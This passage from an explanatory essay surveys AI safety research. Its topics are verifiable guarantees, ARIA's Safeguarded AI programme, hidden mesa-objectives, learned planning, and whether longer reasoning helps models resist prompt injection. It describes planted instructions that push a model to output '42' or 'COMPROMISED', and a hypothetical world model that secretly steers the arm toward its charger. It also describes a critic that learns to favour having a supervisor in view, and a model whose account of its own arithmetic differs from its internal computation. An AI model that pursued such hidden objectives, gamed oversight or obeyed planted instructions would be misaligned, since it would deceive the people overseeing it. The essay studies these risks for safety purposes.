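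Engineers can calibrate on the planner's own choices instead. They run it on 99 problems and record the error of each plan it selects. The guarantee then covers its choices on similar problems. But if the 95th-smallest error is now 15 centimetres and the engineers raise the required clearance from 20 to 35 centimetres, the planner can no longer use many of the plans it chose before. The plans it selects instead may have even larger errors. The engineers therefore have to calibrate again after every change to the margin, the length of the search or the task.

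Refusing plans that end in unfamiliar states doesn't reliably prevent failures, because most of the failed plans in the tests by Tian, Wen and Li looked familiar.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

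They propose a family of methods called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows about them
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

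LeCun's design already has a world model and guardrails. Guaranteed Safe AI, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, adds a verifier and sets stricter requirements for the world model and for the specification, which corresponds to LeCun's guardrails. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The specification should ideally come from public deliberation about acceptable risk.

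Engineers can make a sound claim without an exact prediction by overestimating the range of possible outcomes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of that proposal's co-authors, explains this. A model may be unable to predict a machine's exact temperature and still guarantee that it stays below 50 degrees.

For the coffee arm, a cautious model could assume that a forearm may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the specification says that the cup must have stopped moving by the time a forearm is within 20 centimetres. If the arm needs t seconds to stop, and we ignore the cup's own movement in that time, the distance at which it has to start braking is

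20 + 200 × t centimetres

| Time to stop | Distance at which the arm must start braking |
|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 24 cm |
| 0.1 seconds | 40 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 120 cm |

The detour passes 25 centimetres from the forearm, so an arm that stops in 0.02 seconds can complete it. An arm that takes 0.1 seconds to stop would have to do so before it gets past the person, so the guarantee makes it useless for this job. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to predict what the person will do, but the person can still reach out and knock over a stationary cup, which the specification permits.

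### Proofs about models and the real world

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physical systems never match their models exactly. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its software wouldn't make the lander fail. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%. He expects verification to provide guarantees about rough approximations of the world at best, and only over short periods.

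The reply is that the guarantees are indeed about a model, but every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the real world. Guaranteed Safe AI at least states them where other people can inspect them. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares predictions with observations as the system runs and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. Like the filter that adapts to a wet road, this monitor reacts too late if the first wrong prediction leads to harm.

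Short guarantees can also be enough in some designs. In the *black-box simplex architecture*, an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup controller could still recover, so engineers need to verify just a couple of steps ahead. This works like the safety filters described earlier, and the backup must itself be safe.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Supporters of formal proof have suggested that machines that make DNA should require a proof that each sequence is harmless. Dickson answers that this would require simulating several years of activity in a whole human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers were still simulating 20 minutes of activity in a single minimal cell.

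The reply is to ask a narrower question. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. That test would also reject some useful gene therapies. As with the slow arm that has to stop, engineers get a claim they might be able to prove, but they lose some actions that would have been safe.

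Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes two further objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and the sizes of the networks in the 2026 contest are consistent with that. He also says that if you verify a system against a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

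Moving the problem can still help if the new version is easier. A limit on how fast a forearm can move is easier to test than the full behaviour of a neural network. But this advantage depends on a world model that people can read, and the reply calls for models that human experts can audit. The planners based on LeCun's proposal use learned latent states instead, and no one has shown that such a model covers every outcome that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible middle course in learned world models that predict objects or occupied regions of space, which makes distances explicit. These models can still miss rare or hidden objects.

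According to the reply, the approach is best suited to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and less suited to areas where the outcome depends on what individual people do. By that standard, industrial process control, which interests AMI Labs, is a better candidate than a robot that shares a table with someone, and a chatbot is a poor candidate.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

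The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, launched it. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

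Dalrymple has since cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing models and proofs.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had proved this wrong. First-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code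 on Android devices.

Nora Ammann, who became director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, explains the new plan in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and aims to let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Some systems, possibly including a neural network that controls a power grid, are too hard to verify with a direct proof. For these, she proposes that AI search for a certificate and that a small, trusted program check it.

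There is some evidence that AI can speed up the proving. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification contest, was built largely by an AI coding agent that two researchers at Stony Brook University directed over two months. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but he considers modelling and specification harder. Ammann argues that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to check those carefully.

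The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling easier, because code determines what a program does much more completely than any model predicts what a person will do. The new projects could still help objective-driven systems, since verified software could keep a planner from tampering with the program that checks its plans and could strengthen the sandboxes that LeCun called leaky. Checking whether a learned world model is right about the forearm belongs to the physical applications that ARIA decided not to extend.

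## Does an explicit objective rule out a hidden one?

Even if engineers could verify every guardrail term, the encoder, world model, critic and fast policy in LeCun's design would still be networks whose calculations nobody wrote. In principle, training could produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective that appears nowhere in the cost module, and engineers would not find that objective by reading the guardrail code.

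### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, because they run no search themselves, although training optimised them.

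Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a *mesa-optimiser*. Engineers choose the training objective but not the objective of this internal search. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can't distinguish between two internal objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data.

Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors, or for red things. If they put it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call this mismatch between the training objective and the internal one the *inner alignment* problem, and the difficulty of writing a good cost function the *outer alignment* problem. They are most concerned about a network that behaves well in training without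 having adopted the training objective, because ordinary tests would not reveal the difference.

They also explain why training might favour search. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. If training spends f(x) on building an internal search of strength x and divides the rest among the situations, each situation gets

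(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 100 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², then with one situation the best x is 0.5, and search adds almost nothing. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, and search doubles the total for each situation from 5 to 10. This is a toy model, but it suggests that search is more useful when surroundings are more varied, and a robot that works among people has very varied surroundings.

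### Would a built-in planner make a hidden one less likely?

If engineers build search into a system, a second search learned during training would improve its performance less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest built-in search as a possible remedy for hidden objectives, and add that it lets engineers specify or train the objective directly. They don't expect it to solve the problem completely, because a learned objective can still be wrong outside its training data.

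In the discussion below his critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes says that a planner hidden in the world model is unlikely in this type of system, and that engineers could probably prevent it, though both depend on the details. He has argued elsewhere that engineers can tailor each module's structure and training narrowly to its job. He also thinks separating the modules is useful in itself, because even if the world model and the critic are each a mess of a trillion numbers, engineers know where each is stored, what it is for and how training updates it. He worries more about a system in which every module does its job and the resulting plan is still harmful.

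The coffee arm shows how a narrow training task helps. Suppose its world model contained a hidden search for ways to keep the arm near its charger, and distorted its predictions so that the planner chose plans that kept it there. If the model were trained on fixed recordings, the distortions would increase its prediction error, and it would get no reward for where the arm later went. Training would tend to remove the distortions, unless they appeared only in situations missing from the recordings.

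This protection weakens if engineers let several world models each control an arm and keep the model that best predicts the recordings from its own arm. A model that led its arm into predictable situations would be favoured, even if it contained no search.

Predicting people adds another complication. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may require something like human judgement, including motives, and that a network could reuse this machinery for its own search. A world model that predicts people well may therefore contain much of what a planner needs.

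One commenter on Byrnes's critique agreed that a planner inside the world model was unlikely, but expected the critic and the actor to develop some planning ability and partial world models of their own. The commenter recommended judging modules by their architecture and training instead of their labels. A critic can benefit from looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, an agent that runs a tree search as part of estimating an action's value. Its designers built the search in, but a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar.

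The commenter also described two failures that require no hidden planner. The critic may forecast the long-term cost badly, and the actor may optimise something other than the critic's output. Suppose a supervisor appeared in the coffee arm's training data only on days when nothing went wrong. The critic could learn to forecast a low cost whenever it detects a supervisor, and the planner would then favour plans that bring one into view. That preference would be part of the total that the planner minimises, even though no engineer wrote it.

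### Networks that learned to plan

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two teams studied a type of network called DRC, which runs its layers several times before each move and carries its memory forward. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a separate world model or search program.

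In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions mapped planned routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes sometimes changed when they turned out not to work, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

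A probe might detect a pattern that has no effect on the network's choices, so the researchers also edited the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, erased the short route from the network's internal map, and added the first step of the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits meant to redirect a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

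Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network stored routes in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. Erasing the memory of those 59 channels at each step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. A signal for "push right" spreads to the next square on the right, which gives the network a simple model of what a push does. Obstacles add negative signals that travel back along a route and cancel it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

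The researchers describe this network as a mesa-optimiser whose internal values differ slightly from its training reward. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the network's route signals don't encode length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers exploited this mechanism to make it take the longer one. The mismatch is harmless, and the network still does what its designers trained it to do. The network is therefore good evidence that training can create a planner, but weak evidence that such a planner will pursue a dangerous goal.

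It also doesn't test whether a built-in planner makes a hidden one less likely, because DRC has no built-in planner. To test that, researchers could train agents with and without a built-in planner on the same puzzles and apply the same probes to both. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether planning arises in agents and environments generally.

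Language models can plan too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets by breaking its internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

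*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. A planned word also guides just one line and helps the model do what the user asked. The experiment did not look for a goal that the model keeps from one task to the next.

### Copying the planner into a fast policy

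In LeCun's design, the planner is also a teacher. When it has found a good action a* for a state s, training adjusts the fast policy π to reduce

D(a*, π(s))

where D measures the difference between the two actions. This is sometimes called *compiling* the planner into the policy. The policy can then act without running the world model or calculating any cost.

The guardrail influences a* but does not appear in this formula. If the policy's path is off by 3 centimetres, the training error is the same whether the path is off towards the person's forearm or away from it. The planner's detour passes 25 centimetres from the forearm, 5 centimetres outside the margin. If the policy copies the detour with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, it enters the margin in about 5% of deliveries.

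Averaging can cause a much larger error. Suppose the forearm lies across the direct line, and detours to the left and right are equally good, so the planner takes each detour half the time. A policy trained to minimise the squared difference from the planner's actions learns the average of the two, which goes straight into the forearm. Engineers can avoid this with a policy that represents several actions and picks one, but only if they anticipate the problem.

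The policy can also learn the wrong rule, as in the maze with red doors. If everyone in the training runs wore white sleeves, the policy may steer around white objects instead of forearms. The planner's forearm detector could make the same mistake, but engineers can test the detector separately. The policy's rule is mixed in with everything else the network does.

A compiled policy might learn to plan, as the Sokoban networks did. Hubinger and colleagues expect that limiting a network's computation makes this less likely, because the network then has to rely on rules learned in training. But if the network does search, they expect the same limit to favour an objective that takes less computation over the right one.

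Engineers could restore part of the guardrail during training by adding its cost to the formula:

D(a*, π(s)) + G(f(s, π(s)))

Here f is the world model and G is the guardrail cost of the state that f predicts. Errors towards the forearm now count for more than errors away from it. Engineers can also let the policy control a simulated arm while the planner labels each state with the action it would have chosen. This gives the policy examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. They would have to repeat the training after any change to the guardrail.

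Even with these measures, the arm has no safeguard while it runs. One solution is to check each action the policy proposes with the world model before the arm carries it out, which takes far less computation than planning. But the planner may already be using the agent's only world model, so the check would need a second copy or would have to run when the planner isn't using the model. A safety filter with its own simpler model avoids this conflict.

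A rejected action also needs a replacement. The planner can provide one only if the arm can wait safely in the meantime, and V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan an action.

### Do language models evaluate an objective?

Language-model systems differ in how much they search while they run. The table compares four kinds with a planner of the type LeCun proposes.

| System | What happens at inference | Is an objective evaluated? | Can people read it? |
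|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | The model draws one token after another | No separate one | No |
| Long reasoning | The model writes out working, then an answer | No separate one, though the working may compare options | They can read the working, which may not match the internal calculation |
| Search with a learned score | The system generates candidates and a second network ranks them | Yes | They can read the score but not how the network reached it |
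| Energy-based transformer | The system adjusts a prediction to lower its energy | Yes | They can read the energy but not how the network reached it |
| Planner with guardrails | The system searches for actions with a low predicted cost | Yes | They can read the hand-written terms but not the learned ones |

A network in either of the first two rows may still have learned to search internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for its rhymes. The steps it writes out may not reveal this. When the Anthropic researchers asked the same model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, one set of features had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

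Search with a learned score, such as best-of-n sampling, makes the objective explicit, but the search can exploit errors in the score. The energy-based transformers of Gladstone and colleagues rely more fully on explicit optimisation, because the network supplies only the energy and gradient descent lowers it to produce the output. This resembles the built-in search that Hubinger and colleagues thought might reduce the need for the network to learn a hidden search of its own.

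However, a low-energy prediction isn't necessarily safe, since a convincing threat may fit a crime novel perfectly. Gladstone and colleagues also train the network to make the energy smoother and closer to a bowl shape, which helps gradient descent find low points but doesn't make them any safer. An engineer could add a guardrail cost to the energy, but for text that cost would probably have to be another learned network.

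### Does more reasoning make a model harder to attack?

A model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice that an instruction is malicious. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a website that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED".

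When the rules were clear, more reasoning usually lowered the attacks' success rate, in many cases towards zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In some settings the rate rose before it fell, possibly because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. The researchers also tried attacks that make a model think less.

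The main exception was requests for harmful information. The policy on these left room for interpretation, so attackers could find wordings that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More thinking time helps the judge apply the law but does not fix a badly written law.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open-source models. They limited the length of each model's reasoning, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success at keeping a key secret rose from around 60% to 80%. As in the OpenAI study, refusals of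 harmful requests barely changed.

The results reversed when the researchers checked only the reasoning for unsafe content and ignored the final answer. By that measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. As in LeCun's argument about multiplying errors, small risks add up over many tokens. If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. A later correction may not help if, for example, an attacker has already read a secret key in the reasoning. A harmful sentence in hidden reasoning may have no consequences, but a model that can use tools while it reasons may send a harmful email before it corrects the error.

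*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps a model resist attacks most when the model is already fairly robust. It proposes that the benefit depends on how closely the parts of an attack resemble the training data, so even light training on adversarial examples can make later reasoning more effective. If this is right, long reasoning can supplement safety training but can't replace it.

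Longer reasoning can also make answers worse even without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, but got worse under some other conditions. The researchers designed tasks to find those conditions, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

None of these studies tested a planner that minimises a cost. Such a planner can use extra computation to consider more plans, which also gives it more chances to exploit an error, or to examine each plan more carefully. Suppose the person at the table has a 2% chance of reaching for the saucer. If the world model represents that chance correctly, a planner that samples one possible future for each plan will usually miss the reach. A planner that samples 100 futures for each plan has an 87% chance of including the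 reach at least once, and the guardrail can then assign it a cost.
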